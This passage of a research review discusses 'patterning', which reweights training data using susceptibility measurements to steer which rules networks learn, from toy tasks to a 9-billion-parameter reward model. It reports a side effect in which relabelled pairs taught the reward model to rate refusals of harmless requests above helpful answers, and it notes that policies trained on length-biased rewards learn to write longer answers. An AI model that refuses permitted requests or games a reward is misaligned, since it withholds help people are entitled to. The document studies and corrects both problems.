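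Wang and Murfet expect measurement to take less compute relative to training as models get larger. Training compute grows roughly with the square of model size, because larger models also need more data, while the compute needed to measure a fixed set of texts grows only in proportion to model size. This advantage disappears if developers score all the training data, because the number of texts then grows with the model. Wang and Murfet suggest training a second model to predict the scores, or intervening only during short critical periods of training.

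### Whether a simpler rule would have worked

The circuit's disappearance at weight 0 is unsurprising, because a loss that ignores repeated pairs does little to reward a circuit that predicts them. The experiment would be more informative about patterning if choosing tokens by the measured scores had worked better than choosing them by a simple rule, for instance by producing the same change in the circuit with fewer side effects.

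Baker and colleagues had already defined an induction pattern as a pair of tokens that repeats within a text, where the second token follows the first no more than 5% of the time in general. As a control, Wang and Murfet could have reweighted tokens by this definition, which needs no posterior sampling. They don't report doing this, or reweighting the same number of random tokens. They compare their reweighted networks only with unweighted ones.

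Şahin, Feucht and colleagues tested a similar rule for suppressing the circuit (*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, 2025). They trained a model with 1 billion parameters and ignored the loss on every token that completed a pair already present in the text, which excluded 31.7% of tokens. The number of heads with a prefix-matching score above 0.8 fell from 12 out of 128 to one.

They also trained a control model, ignoring the same number of tokens but choosing them at random. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model correctly continued repeated random sequences 93.7% of the time and the control model 93.5%, compared with only 13.3% for the model trained with the rule. The choice of tokens therefore caused the drop. The researchers made that choice without susceptibilities, in a model more than 300 times as large as Wang and Murfet's.

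The rule also raised the model's loss on ordinary text, which was 3.76 after 5,000 steps, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model. But the model could still infer answers from examples when copying would not help. On 34 tasks of this kind, its accuracy at the end of training averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. When Şahin and colleagues made sure the correct answer never appeared among the examples, the model trained with the rule did better, scoring 22.1% against 15.1%.

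Simple methods for strengthening the circuit have had more mixed results. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, added artificial snippets to the training text of models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. In the version closest to the induction pattern, each snippet was a run of 20 random tokens, repeated once. In the two smaller models, the snippets led to induction heads in earlier layers. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text had 12 heads with some copying activity, while the model trained with snippets had 6.

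Sabry and Belz then disabled the heads with the highest induction scores in each layer. At the smallest model size, accuracy on a set of simple tasks fell by 22.6% in the model trained on natural text, but by only 4.9% in the one trained with repeated snippets. The larger models showed a smaller gap in the same direction. The snippets apparently produced induction heads that the model relied on less. Training with snippets also made the model worse at predicting natural text at every size.

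Some of the extra heads that Wang and Murfet found at weight 4 may also be redundant. A prefix-matching score measures where a head attends, but not how much the network depends on it, and Wang and Murfet do not report disabling the heads to check.

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained two-layer models on natural text selected for its share of passages with repeated word pairs. A higher share led to stronger induction heads but had no clear effect on when they began to form, which depended on the batch size and the length of the passages. These results may be compatible with Wang and Murfet's, because a prefix-matching score that rises more steeply from the same starting point reaches any given level sooner.

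Aoyama and colleagues also found that the number of repeated pairs alone does not predict whether the circuit forms. They generated text from natural word-pair statistics and varied how often an earlier token recurred and how often the same token then followed it. With repeated pairs equally common, induction heads formed when tokens recurred at 10% of positions and copying was correct 90% of the time, but not when these percentages were swapped.

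Giving repeated pairs more weight strengthened the circuit, possibly because it made copying look much more reliable in the loss than it is in the text. If copying gives the right answer 20% of the time, multiplying the weight of those cases by four makes them count for half of the total weight.

The results show that Wang and Murfet's scores can identify useful training tokens, but not that they do so better than a simple rule. The scores might be more useful for a circuit whose function is unknown, because researchers would have no rule to apply. This experiment cannot test that possibility, because researchers already knew what the induction circuit does and which component corresponds to it. The experiment changes the strength of one circuit, whereas Wang and Murfet's later bracket task concerns which of two rules a network learns.

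### Removing one grouping of tokens and creating another

Wang and Murfet also designed two data interventions by hand. They started from a map of the network's susceptibilities, in which each point is a token in its context and tokens with similar susceptibilities tend to lie close together. UMAP draws the map by reducing the 16 values for each token to two dimensions. In an earlier map of the same network, Wang and colleagues had noticed that spaces and line breaks formed a separate "fin". The order of these tokens along the fin depended on how many spacing tokens came directly before them, which suggests that the network tracks the length of a run of spacing tokens.

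To remove the fin, Wang and Murfet replaced each run of spaces in the training text with a single space, or with a single line break if the run ended in line breaks. They trained a new network on this text and mapped its susceptibilities on the original text. The tokens that had formed the fin were now spread out towards one end of the map.

To create a new fin, the researchers edited the closing curly brackets that are common in computer code. Each bracket had a 50% chance of becoming a run of 1 to 50 brackets. After the model was trained on this text, a new fin of brackets and similar tokens appeared on the map, again ordered by how many came before.

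Creating a structure is a stronger test than removing one because a structure can be lost in many ways. Poor training or a lack of relevant examples might be enough. To create the bracket fin, Wang and Murfet had to predict which data would produce a grouping that the original network lacked, and how that grouping would be organised. However, they based the prediction on an analogy with the spacing fin, not on the patterning equation.

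Wang and Murfet mapped the new network on text with long runs of brackets but the original network on ordinary text, which has few such runs. Some of the difference between the maps may therefore come from the text rather than the networks. Mapping the original network on the edited text would have settled this. UMAP can also distort distances and densities, so a fin is only indirect evidence of a mechanism that counts tokens.

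The side effects were modest. On ordinary text, the network with the bracket fin had almost the same loss as the original. The network trained without runs of spaces did slightly worse, but the difference nearly vanished on text without such runs. Susceptibilities for numbers also changed in both networks, although neither edit targeted them.

### Predicting which data will speed up learning

Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, used susceptibilities to predict the effect of training data and then tested the prediction by retraining. They generated 16×16 grids by filling each cell at random with probability h, and kept only the grids that percolate, meaning that a connected path of full cells runs from bottom to top. They trained a transformer with 15 million parameters on grids with h between 0.35 and 0.6 to predict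 the cells one by one, starting from the bottom row.

Most cells make little difference to whether a path exists. The researchers therefore focused on critical cells, which must be full for a path to remain possible, given the cells the network has already seen. They measured how the network's average loss would respond to a change in h, counting only the part from predictions at critical cells. This susceptibility was positive throughout the range and larger for smaller h. They took this to mean the network could learn more about paths from sparse grids than from dense ones.

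The prediction depended on the choice of cells. When Hitchcock and colleagues counted every cell, the susceptibility was negative for low h and positive for high h, and it shrank towards zero during training. It mainly reflected how well the network had adjusted to the whole range of densities.

They then trained new networks on data that favoured either sparse or dense grids. They tested every network on the same mix of 16,384 grids, removing the top half of each grid and having the network fill it in. The score was the average height of the tallest connected cluster, which would be 16 if every completed grid had a path. As predicted, networks whose training data favoured sparse grids learned to complete paths faster, and those whose data favoured dense grids learned more slowly.

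Hitchcock and colleagues also checked whether measurements that need less computation would have given the same prediction. The loss at each density did not favour sparse grids, and the size of its gradient was too noisy to be useful. Measuring how closely the gradient at each density agreed with the gradient for critical cells worked better. This measure ranked the densities consistently throughout training, but it changed sign twice while the network was learning about paths and separated the densities less clearly. At least part of the prediction could therefore be made without sampling from the posterior.

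An even simpler method would be to count the critical cells. Sparse grids probably have more of them, because a thin path leaves fewer alternative routes, but the comparison did not include this count. The study also did not look for a circuit that detects paths. It shows that susceptibilities can help predict how quickly a network acquires an ability, but not that they can predict the mechanism behind it.

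## Choosing between two rules that fit the same training data

In their second experiment, Wang and Murfet tried to control which of two rules a network learns, as in the maze problem. They took the task and 30 trained networks from Li and colleagues, who had used this task and the question-forming task to study whether a network's internal structure predicts its behaviour.

### Counting brackets or checking that they nest

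The network reads a string of up to 40 round brackets and answers true or false. Each string can be drawn as a path that starts at height zero, going up a step for each opening bracket and down a step for each closing bracket. The counting rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so the path ends at zero. The nesting rule also requires that the path never goes below zero, which means every closing bracket has an earlier opening bracket to pair with.

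| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | True | True | Training |
| `(()()(` | False | False | Training |
| `())(()` | True | False | Test only |

The two rules disagree only about strings like the last one. Li and colleagues left all such strings out of the training set, which had 200,000 distinct strings, half true under both rules and half false under both. They trained each network on the full set five times, then tested it on 1,000 strings of the omitted kind. They counted "false", the nesting rule's answer, as correct, so a network that checks nesting has an out-of-distribution accuracy of 1 and one that counts has an accuracy of 0. This scoring is a convention, since the training data fit both rules equally well.

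Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers with one to three layers, varying the number of attention heads, the random starting weights, the order of the data and the weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. All the networks got at least 99% of ordinary strings right, but their answers on the omitted strings ranged from all true to all false. These answers depended heavily on depth, with no one-layer network learning to nest, only 2% of two-layer networks leaning towards counting, and three-layer networks varying the most. In extreme cases, changing only the random starting weights or only the order of the data shifted accuracy on the omitted strings by more than 0.9.

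Counting was easier to learn exactly than nesting. By the end of training, 66 networks answered "true" to every omitted string, while only three answered "false" to every one. Networks could settle on counting as soon as they had mastered the training data, but those that settled on nesting often did so much later. Most "nesting" networks followed the rule on most strings but not all.

### Finding strings that favour one rule

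Wang and Murfet chose 30 of these networks, with two or three layers, because the group included both kinds. They sampled around each network's weights to measure how strongly its LLC would respond to extra weight on each of 1,024 strings drawn at random from the training distribution. Larger SGLD steps made the sampling unstable, so they used small steps and 20,000 draws per network. This required about 20 million string evaluations per network, compared with the one million strings each network had trained on.

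They then averaged the susceptibilities over the three networks with the highest out-of-distribution accuracy (0.915, 0.914 and 0.911) to represent nesting, and over the three with the lowest (0.111, 0.001 and 0.000) to represent counting. Write χ_N(x) and χ_C(x) for the two averages for string x. To favour nesting, the target is to lower the LLC of the nesting solution by a small amount and raise that of the counting solution by the same amount. The patterning equation then changes the weight of string x in proportion to

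(a + b)·χ_C(x) − (b + c)·χ_N(x)

Here a is the sum of χ_N² over the strings, c is the sum of χ_C², and b is the sum of the products χ_N·χ_C. If a = c, the two factors are equal and the solution is proportional to χ_C(x) − χ_N(x), which Wang and Murfet call the susceptibility gap. They use the gap to approximate the full solution. They derive it by assuming both a = c and b = 0, but a = c is enough.

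The strings with the largest gaps in each direction had recognisable shapes:

- **Almost nested:** a correctly nested string followed by two extra closing brackets, such as `()()))`. Extra weight on these strings should raise the LLC of nesting relative to that of counting, and so favour counting.
- **Almost equal:** a string with two more of one bracket than of the other, whose path spends more steps below zero than above, such as `)())()`. Extra weight on these should favour nesting.

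This step relied on human judgement. The most extreme strings in the second direction were true under both rules, but Wang and Murfet could not see a clear pattern in them, so they used false strings that were nearly as extreme. The first pattern is based on few examples. About 500 in every 100,000 random strings fit the exact definition of "almost nested", so a sample of 1,024, half of them true, should contain only two or three.

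### Retraining on the new data

Because both kinds of string were uncommon, Wang and Murfet wrote procedures to generate more. For the almost-nested dataset, they removed 36,600 of the original false strings at random and added two copies each of 18,300 generated strings. For the almost-equal dataset, they removed 67,100 false strings and added four copies each of 19,000 generated ones. The additions made up about 18% of the first dataset and 36% of the second.

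They trained 100 new networks on each dataset, including the original, one for each combination of 10 random seeds and 10 orderings of the data. They also estimated how the new data changed the LLCs of 15 of Li and colleagues' three-layer networks.

| Training data | Mean out-of-distribution accuracy | LLC of counting networks | LLC of nesting networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 | – | – |
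| With almost-nested strings | 0.004 | Hardly changed | Rose substantially |
| With almost-equal strings | 0.497 | Fell | Fell much further |

With almost-nested strings, all 100 networks learned to count, although 100 runs cannot rule out a rare exception. With almost-equal strings, more networks learned the nesting rule than before, but many still did not.

Unlike the mazes with the cheese away from the corner, the added strings were consistent with both rules, which give the answer "false" for all of them. Checking the new strings one by one would have revealed no wrong labels and no hints about which rule the developers wanted. Yet adding these almost-nested strings eliminated one of the two behaviours on a kind of input that never appeared in training.

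The direction of the effect was not obvious beforehand either. Strings that narrowly fail to nest eliminated nesting, though a teacher might well use such strings to teach correct nesting. The susceptibilities gave the right direction in both cases.

### The LLC that moved the wrong way

The almost-nested data raised the LLC of nesting and barely changed that of counting, as intended. Wang and Murfet had expected the almost-equal data to raise the LLC of counting, but it lowered it. The posterior still shifted toward nesting because the LLC of nesting fell much further, and when both solutions fit equally well, the posterior's preference depends only on the difference between their LLCs.

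Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for linear response, which is plausible because it replaced most of the false strings. In the later *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues estimate that their own reweightings are far outside the linear range, and they rely on the theory only for the direction of the intervention. But in the bracket task the LLC of counting moved in the wrong direction, which is a worse failure than moving by the wrong amount. The almost-nested change was also large, at half the share of the data, and it had the predicted effect.

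Researchers could test this explanation without training new networks by estimating the LLCs of the same 15 networks on datasets with only 1%, 5% or 10% almost-equal strings. If the LLC of counting rises at first and falls only at higher percentages, the size of the change caused the mistake. If it falls from the start, the mistake came earlier.

Wang and Murfet may have made an earlier mistake in how they used the gap. A string has a large gap in favour of nesting whenever χ_C is well above χ_N, which can happen when both are negative. Adding such a string lowers both LLCs, and lowers that of nesting more, which is the pattern they observed. If so, linear response need not have failed, because the gap guarantees only a change in one LLC relative to the other, and they had expected more from it.

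This is most likely to happen if nesting networks have larger susceptibilities overall than counting networks. Suppose they are typically three times as large, and b = 0. Then a = 9c, and the full equation ranks strings by 9χ_C − χ_N, which depends mostly on how the strings affect counting networks, whereas the simple gap, χ_C − χ_N, depends mostly on how they affect nesting networks. Both new datasets did change the LLC of nesting networks far more than that of counting networks, as one would expect if the gap had selected strings mostly by their effect on nesting networks. Averaging the measured χ_C over the almost-equal strings in the original sample would show whether it was already negative there.

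The strings Wang and Murfet generated may also differ from the ones they measured. They described a visible pattern and produced thousands of strings to match it, but the networks may have responded to some other feature of the originals. Measuring the susceptibilities of the generated strings before retraining would guard against this.

### Why steering worked better towards counting

Part of the asymmetry comes from the starting point. Mean accuracy started at 0.310, so it could fall by at most 0.310 but rise by up to 0.690. The almost-nested data lowered it by 0.306, and the almost-equal data raised it by 0.187. These shifts are closer in size than the outcomes suggest, since one was complete and the other partial. Still, the almost-equal data produced the smaller shift, even though accuracy had more room to rise than to fall and this data had twice the share of added strings.

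Wang and Murfet attribute the difference to the larger marginal effect of adding strings of a rarer type. In random data, almost-equal strings are about seven times as common as almost-nested ones (3,700 per 100,000 against 500). The proportions in the training data are consistent with this explanation. Almost-nested strings increased 74-fold, from about 0.25% of the data to 18.5%, while almost-equal strings increased 20-fold, from about 1.9% to 37%.

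However, rarity is not a separate term in the patterning equation. The predicted effect is the susceptibility multiplied by the change in share, and the share of almost-equal strings rose by nearly twice as many percentage points. If networks respond more strongly to a type of string because they have seen little of it, its susceptibility should already be larger. Otherwise, the explanation must be that the effect levels off as more strings of one type are added, which would mean the response isn't linear. Training networks with several different amounts of each type would test this, but Wang and Murfet used only one amount of each.

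Li and colleagues' results suggest another reason: nesting takes longer to learn. By the end of training, only 53% of their networks had settled near either rule. Training on the almost-equal data may have pushed the networks toward nesting but ended before they reached it. If so, longer training on the same data should raise the mean above 0.497.

The success in the other direction may have a simpler cause than the LLC. The theory compares two solutions with equal loss, but most nesting networks only approximate the rule. Almost-nested strings made up so little of the original data that a network could get every one of them wrong and still have more than 99% accuracy. If some nesting networks made these errors, the new dataset penalised them directly, because they were now wrong on 18% of their training data. Networks that nested perfectly could have kept the nesting rule, but they were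 rare to begin with. Counting would then have replaced nesting because it had a lower loss. The errors would also make the LLC estimates harder to interpret, since the estimates assume that the trained weights are close to a minimum of the loss on the new data. Testing the original nesting networks on the generated strings would show whether they made these errors.

Some of the partial success towards nesting could come from a third rule, so it also needs checking. Of the 30 one-layer networks that Li and colleagues trained without weight decay, 18 judged the omitted strings by the first bracket alone, answering "false" whenever it was a closing bracket. This shortcut gives an out-of-distribution accuracy of about 0.55, because about 55% of the test strings start with a closing bracket. These networks did not use it on ordinary strings, where it would have misjudged half of the false ones.

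The almost-equal data make this shortcut more reliable. Wang and Murfet's procedure requires the path to have spent at least as many steps below zero as above it at every step. Taken literally, this means that every generated string begins with a closing bracket. The share of false training strings that do so rises from about 50% to about 85%, and no true string does. A network that relied more on the first bracket would move towards an accuracy of 0.55 without learning to nest. Li and colleagues found no deeper networks that used the shortcut, but those networks had trained on the original data. Scoring the retrained networks only on test strings that begin with an opening bracket would show whether they use the shortcut or the nesting rule, because the shortcut accepts all of these strings and the nesting rule rejects them.

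Changing the network's design could steer it towards nesting more strongly than the almost-equal data did. In Li and colleagues' experiments, all 30 two-layer networks with the highest weight decay learned the nesting rule, at least approximately, from the original data. The same weight decay made three-layer networks more likely to count. Strings chosen to steer one architecture may therefore have a different effect on another.

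### Behaviour and mechanism in the retrained networks

Wang and Murfet judge which algorithm patterning selected by the retrained networks' accuracy on the omitted strings. They treat high accuracy as a sign of one algorithm and low accuracy as a sign of the other, and do not report looking for the corresponding structures inside the 300 networks.

Li and colleagues had already found that some attention heads distinguish positions where the path is below zero from those where it is not, information needed for nesting but not for counting. Among their two- and three-layer networks, 96% of those with a head that did this on ordinary strings rejected more than half of the omitted strings. However, about a third of the networks that rejected more than half had no such head. Running the same test on Wang and Murfet's retrained networks would show whether the new data changed how common these heads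 are, as well as changing the networks' answers.

Even a positive result would not identify the mechanism. Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all earlier positions and retested the networks. Networks with heads that always favoured positions below zero then nested less, as expected if those heads implemented the nesting rule. Many other networks had heads that favoured positions below zero only when the whole string ended there. These networks nested more after the change, so those heads had been reducing nesting even though their presence predicted it. On ordinary strings, the same change lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average. A head's role on the training data was therefore a poor guide to its role on the omitted strings, which distinguish the two rules.

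### What the researchers needed to know in advance

Wang and Murfet knew both rules before they began, and they had networks that followed each one, at least approximately. The method needs both kinds of network because the susceptibility gap compares measurements made around two different sets of weights. Both were available only because Li and colleagues had trained 270 networks on data that happened to produce some of each. If every network had learned to count, there would have been no nesting solution to measure, and the LLC target would have consisted only of raising the complexity of counting, the part that failed.

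Wang and Murfet also identified the two kinds of network by testing them with strings on which the rules disagree. A developer with such strings, and a view about the right answers, could add them to the training data with the correct labels, as researchers did with the mazes. Wang and Murfet do not compare patterning with this alternative, and they report no control in which they replaced the same number of false strings with others chosen by hand or at random.

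The approach would have a clearer advantage where developers can recognise a good network but cannot produce enough correctly labelled examples of the cases where good and bad networks differ. A few test cases might be enough to sort existing networks into two groups, and developers could then use susceptibilities to find ordinary training data that favours the better group. The bracket task only imitates this situation, since a computer can generate and label any number of strings on which the networks differ.

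## Reducing style bias in a reward model

In *Patterning in Practice* (September 2026), Wang and colleagues applied patterning, which had earlier been used on tiny networks, to a practical problem in a reward model with 9 billion parameters. They tried to stop the model from scoring long, heavily formatted answers higher than their content deserves.

### How length becomes a substitute for quality

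Reinforcement learning from human feedback needs a score for every answer the language model produces during training, far more scores than people could supply. Developers therefore train a second network, the reward model, to predict people's judgements. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number as the score.

A reward model learns from preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one labelled "chosen" because someone judged it better, the other "rejected". If the model's scores for them are r₁ and r₂, the usual formula for the probability that the chosen answer is better is

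1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

The loss is minus the logarithm of this probability. When both answers score the same, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. When the chosen answer scores two points higher, they are 0.88 and 0.13.

Earlier research cited by Wang and colleagues found that the longer answer is chosen in 56–63% of pairs in open preference datasets. Reward models trained on such data turn this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and score, and language models trained to earn high scores then learn to write longer answers. As in the maze, the training data are ambiguous. When the better answer is also the longer one, the data do not determine whether the reward model learns to judge quality or length.

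### Separating style from correctness

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that varies the correctness and style of answers independently. It has 1,327 prompts covering chat, code, mathematics and safety, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. Both answers come in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. For a prompt about Schrödinger's cat, the correct short answer says the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, and the incorrect one says "entanglement" instead. One reward model scored these at 4.48 and 4.47, but gave 4.66 to a longer version of the incorrect answer.

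Pairing each style of correct answer with each style of incorrect answer gives nine comparisons per prompt, which fall into three splits. The last two columns show how a model would do if it ignored content.

| Split | Style of the correct answer | Accuracy if the more elaborate answer always wins | Accuracy if the plainer answer always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | More elaborate than the incorrect one | 100% | 0% |
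| Normal | The same | About 50% | About 50% |
| Hard | Plainer than the incorrect one | 0% | 100% |

A rise in Hard accuracy can therefore mean that a model has lost its bias towards elaborate answers or that it has gained the opposite bias. If style did not affect the scores, accuracy would be about the same on all three splits. The top-ranked model in the original study was 89.0% accurate on Easy and 46.6% accurate on Hard, which is worse than guessing.

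### Turning the benchmark into a target

Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B Instruct, an open language model from Google, as a reward model on the public dataset Skywork-Reward-Preference. They dropped 2,504 pairs whose two answers became identical because the software cut the text off too early, which left 74,508 pairs.

The observables were the model's losses on the RM-Bench splits. The simpler version used three observables, one per split, with a target of +2 for the Easy loss, −1 for Normal and −2 for Hard. The Easy target was meant to make the model worse on that split, because part of its accuracy there came from the style shortcut. The finer version used fifteen observables, one for each split in each of five domains. Two of these domains cover safety, one with harmful requests and the other with harmless requests that sound alarming. The target was to raise the Easy loss and lower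 the Hard loss by equal amounts within each domain, while keeping the Normal loss unchanged.

The researchers used the patterning equation to turn each target into one weight per training pair and retrained Gemma on the reweighted data. They chose the three-part target and its strength after trying several combinations.

At that strength, the linear equation predicts that the Normal loss will fall by about 1 and the Hard loss by about 2. A loss cannot fall below zero, and a model that gives every answer the same score has a loss of only 0.69, so the Normal loss probably could not fall by as much as 1. The change is therefore too large for the linear approximation to hold, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and only the experiment could show whether the calculated direction was still useful.

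The large changes also gave negative weights to 5.3% of pairs with three observables and 18.1% with fifteen. Training cannot use a negative weight directly, because the loss would fall without limit as the chosen answer's score dropped. The researchers instead swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on these pairs and used the weight's absolute value.

Swapping the chosen and rejected answers is a rough substitute for giving the pair a negative weight. Both reverse the pair's gradient, but swapping also multiplies it by e^f, where f is the chosen answer's lead in points. For a lead of two points, the gradient is 7.4 times as large as it should be under the equation. Swapping also edits the data instead of only reweighting it. With fifteen observables, the new model trained on about 13,500 pairs with their original judgement reversed.

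### How much the bias fell

The results are averages over five training runs with different random seeds.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Three-observable target | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Fifteen-observable target | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

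Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points with the simpler target and by 10.2 with the finer one, each with a standard error of 1.2. The gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17 with the simpler target and 29 with the finer one. Normal accuracy, which depends least on style, hardly changed. With the simpler target, a loss on Easy mostly offset the gain on Hard. This is roughly what should happen when a model stops relying on style but gets no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

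The averages conceal large differences between domains. With the simpler target, accuracy changed as follows.

| Domain | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5% → 65.5% | 29.9% → 65.9% |
| Code | 73.0% → 73.2% | 29.1% → 29.4% |
| Mathematics | 88.7% → 77.3% | 21.4% → 35.2% |
| Harmful requests | 99.1% → 92.8% | 96.9% → 99.8% |
| Harmless requests that sound alarming | 96.3% → 52.2% | 74.9% → 89.1% |

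The intervention succeeded most clearly in chat, where the gap between Easy and Hard closed and average accuracy over the three splits rose from 64.5% to 68.6%. It had no visible effect in code, and it reversed the bias on harmless but alarming requests.

The finer target could in principle have corrected this unevenness, but the resulting changes had little relation to those the researchers specified. They set the largest change for code, twice the one for mathematics, but hard accuracy rose by 22.7 points in mathematics and only 2.1 in code, with a standard error of 2.2. The equation gave them a useful overall direction but little control over each domain.

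The last column of the results gives scores on a separate benchmark, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which uses new human prompts. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on its predecessor. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), most of its cases require the model to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing would give 25%. The simpler target lowered the score by 1.4 points and the finer one by 4.3.

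The finer target did better than the simpler one on RM-Bench overall but worse on the independent benchmark. This could be due to overfitting, because fifteen observables let the weights fit the peculiarities of RM-Bench more closely than three do. Another possible cause is the larger share of swapped labels. Retraining with the negative weights set to zero would help separate these two explanations.

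A gentler three-part target, which Wang and colleagues report in an appendix, may be the best compromise. It raised Hard accuracy by 9.2 points, almost as much as the finer target did, and lowered the RewardBench 2 score by only 0.2, well within the margin of error.

### Tracing a side effect to 2,112 training pairs

The simpler target's worst side effect was on harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The correct response to these is to help rather than refuse. Easy accuracy on them fell by 44.1 points and Normal accuracy by 16.8. A language model trained with such a reward model could learn to refuse reasonable requests.

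Since every training pair has its own weight, Wang and colleagues could look for the cause in the data. They suspected pairs in which a long, helpful answer had beaten a short refusal, because an intervention against length would tend to lower the weights of these pairs. They searched for phrases such as "I cannot help" and found 3,466 pairs in which only the rejected answer was a refusal. These pairs had an average weight of 0.51, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset and 0.96 for pairs in which only the chosen answer was a refusal.

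The effect was strongest on the 2,112 pairs where the chosen answer had more than twice as many words as the refusal. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, and the researchers had swapped the labels on 27% of them. On the swapped pairs, the model was learning to score a refusal above a helpful answer. Almost all the pairs came from the part of WildGuard that contains harmless requests in suspicious wording.

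Pairs with an equally lopsided word count but no refusal on the rejected side had an average weight of 0.56. Length therefore explains about 60% of the drop from 0.97 to 0.27, and the rest is specific to refusals.

To test the diagnosis, the researchers set the weights of the 2,112 pairs back to 1, left the others unchanged, and trained five new models. Easy accuracy on harmless requests fell by 13.3 points instead of 44.1, so the reset removed about two-thirds of the damage. Overall Hard accuracy rose slightly, to 57.0%, and the drop on RewardBench 2 stayed at 1.4 points. This is stronger evidence than the correlation between weights and refusals, because the researchers predicted the effect of a change before making it. Resetting 2,112 other pairs with equally lopsided lengths would show how much of the recovery depended on refusals.

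The finer target avoided most of the problem without a manual repair. Easy accuracy on harmless requests fell by only 1.7 points, and the 2,112 pairs had about the same weights as the rest of the data. But it lowered the RewardBench 2 score by three points more than the repaired simple target did, and it gained less on Hard. In this case, inspecting the weights and correcting one group of pairs by hand worked better on both measures than adding observables to the equation.

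The researchers could start this investigation only because RM-Bench has a separate category for such requests. If all its safety prompts had been harmful, the benchmark would have shown no collapse.

### Whether length alone would have done the job

Length is the surface feature most closely related to the weights from the simpler target, with a correlation of −0.23 between a pair's weight and the extra words in its chosen answer. Bullet points, headings and other formatting also correlate weakly with the weights, but those correlations almost vanish among pairs whose answers are similar in length. The intervention therefore acted mainly against length, although RM-Bench also varies formatting. With the finer target, even the correlation with length nearly disappears.

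Wang and colleagues also tested a rule based only on word counts. They reduced the weight of pairs whose chosen answer was longer, increased the weight of pairs whose chosen answer was shorter, and left pairs with extreme length differences unchanged. In a single run, Hard accuracy rose from 42.0% to 72.0%, but Easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 46.3% and the RewardBench 2 score dropped by 9.4 points. Patterning lowered that score by 1.5 points in the matching run.

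The rule failed partly because it was so strong. A chosen answer one standard deviation longer than average received a weight of about −1.5, and one that was one standard deviation shorter received about 3.4. The rule would have been 4.4 times weaker if one standard deviation of length had changed the weight by one standard deviation of patterning's weights. The researchers acknowledge that they did not tune the rule and that another strength might give a better trade-off. The comparison shows that patterning beats a crude length penalty, but a well-chosen penalty might do as well with almost no computation.

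That matters because measuring the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours of computing on Nvidia B200 data-centre chips, and every new target needs another full training run.

### Reusing the weights on other models

Calculating the weights would be easier to justify if one set worked for many models. Wang and colleagues used the weights calculated for the 9-billion-parameter model to train three others, without measuring any new susceptibilities. These are the changes with the simpler target, in percentage points.

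| Model | Easy | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | −17.7 | +16.0 | −3.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −16.0 | +13.6 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.1 | +2.8 | −0.6 |

The weights worked about as well elsewhere in the Gemma family as on the original model. Developers might therefore measure susceptibilities on a small model and apply the weights to a larger one. On Meta's Llama, the gain had a standard error of 1.6 and may be close to zero. The finer target did worse on Llama, lowering the RewardBench 2 score by 4.8 points while raising the Hard score by 1.9.

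Wang and colleagues think the transfer suggests that the weights capture something about the data and not just about one model. The Llama result limits that interpretation, because weights that reflected only the data should have worked on Llama too. Llama's architecture may not be the cause, since its learning rate was also five times that of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model.

### Two other ways to reduce the bias

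Patterning's closest competitor, *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), requires no changes to the training data and no retraining. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations down into many features, only a few of them active at a time. The researchers generated 500 pairs of answers that differed only in Markdown formatting, found the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting, and switched those features off while the reward model was scoring. Across six reward models built on Llama, this raised Hard accuracy by 7.3 points on average and 10.3 at most.

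In one variant, Sun and colleagues picked the features using answers from RM-Bench itself, which makes it the fairer comparison with patterning. This variant raised Hard accuracy on one Llama model by 13.2 points, close to patterning's 14.2. Easy accuracy fell by 6.9 points, about half as much as with patterning. Overall accuracy rose by 2.0 points, whereas patterning lowered it by 0.4. The comparison is rough because the two methods were tested on different models, but it shows no clear advantage for patterning.

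Their experiments also show why Hard accuracy means little on its own. When they subtracted the average effect of formatting from the activations, without separating it into features, one model's Hard accuracy rose from 47.3% to 81.5%. But its Easy accuracy fell to 20.8%, and its overall accuracy was barely better than guessing.

Companies usually address this by collecting and checking more preference data. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million pairs and kept 26 million. People checked a small part of the data using search engines and other tools, and language models then labelled similar pairs with those verified examples as a guide. The results on RM-Bench are far better than any achieved with patterning.

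| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B with patterning (three observables) | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B with curated data | 91.3% | 79.9% | 57.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with curated data | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |

An experimental version of the largest model, which also trained on discarded pairs with reversed labels, reached 93.5% on Hard. The researchers had reversed those labels because the original judgements appeared to be wrong. Patterning instead reverses labels to move a benchmark score, even where the original judgement was sound.

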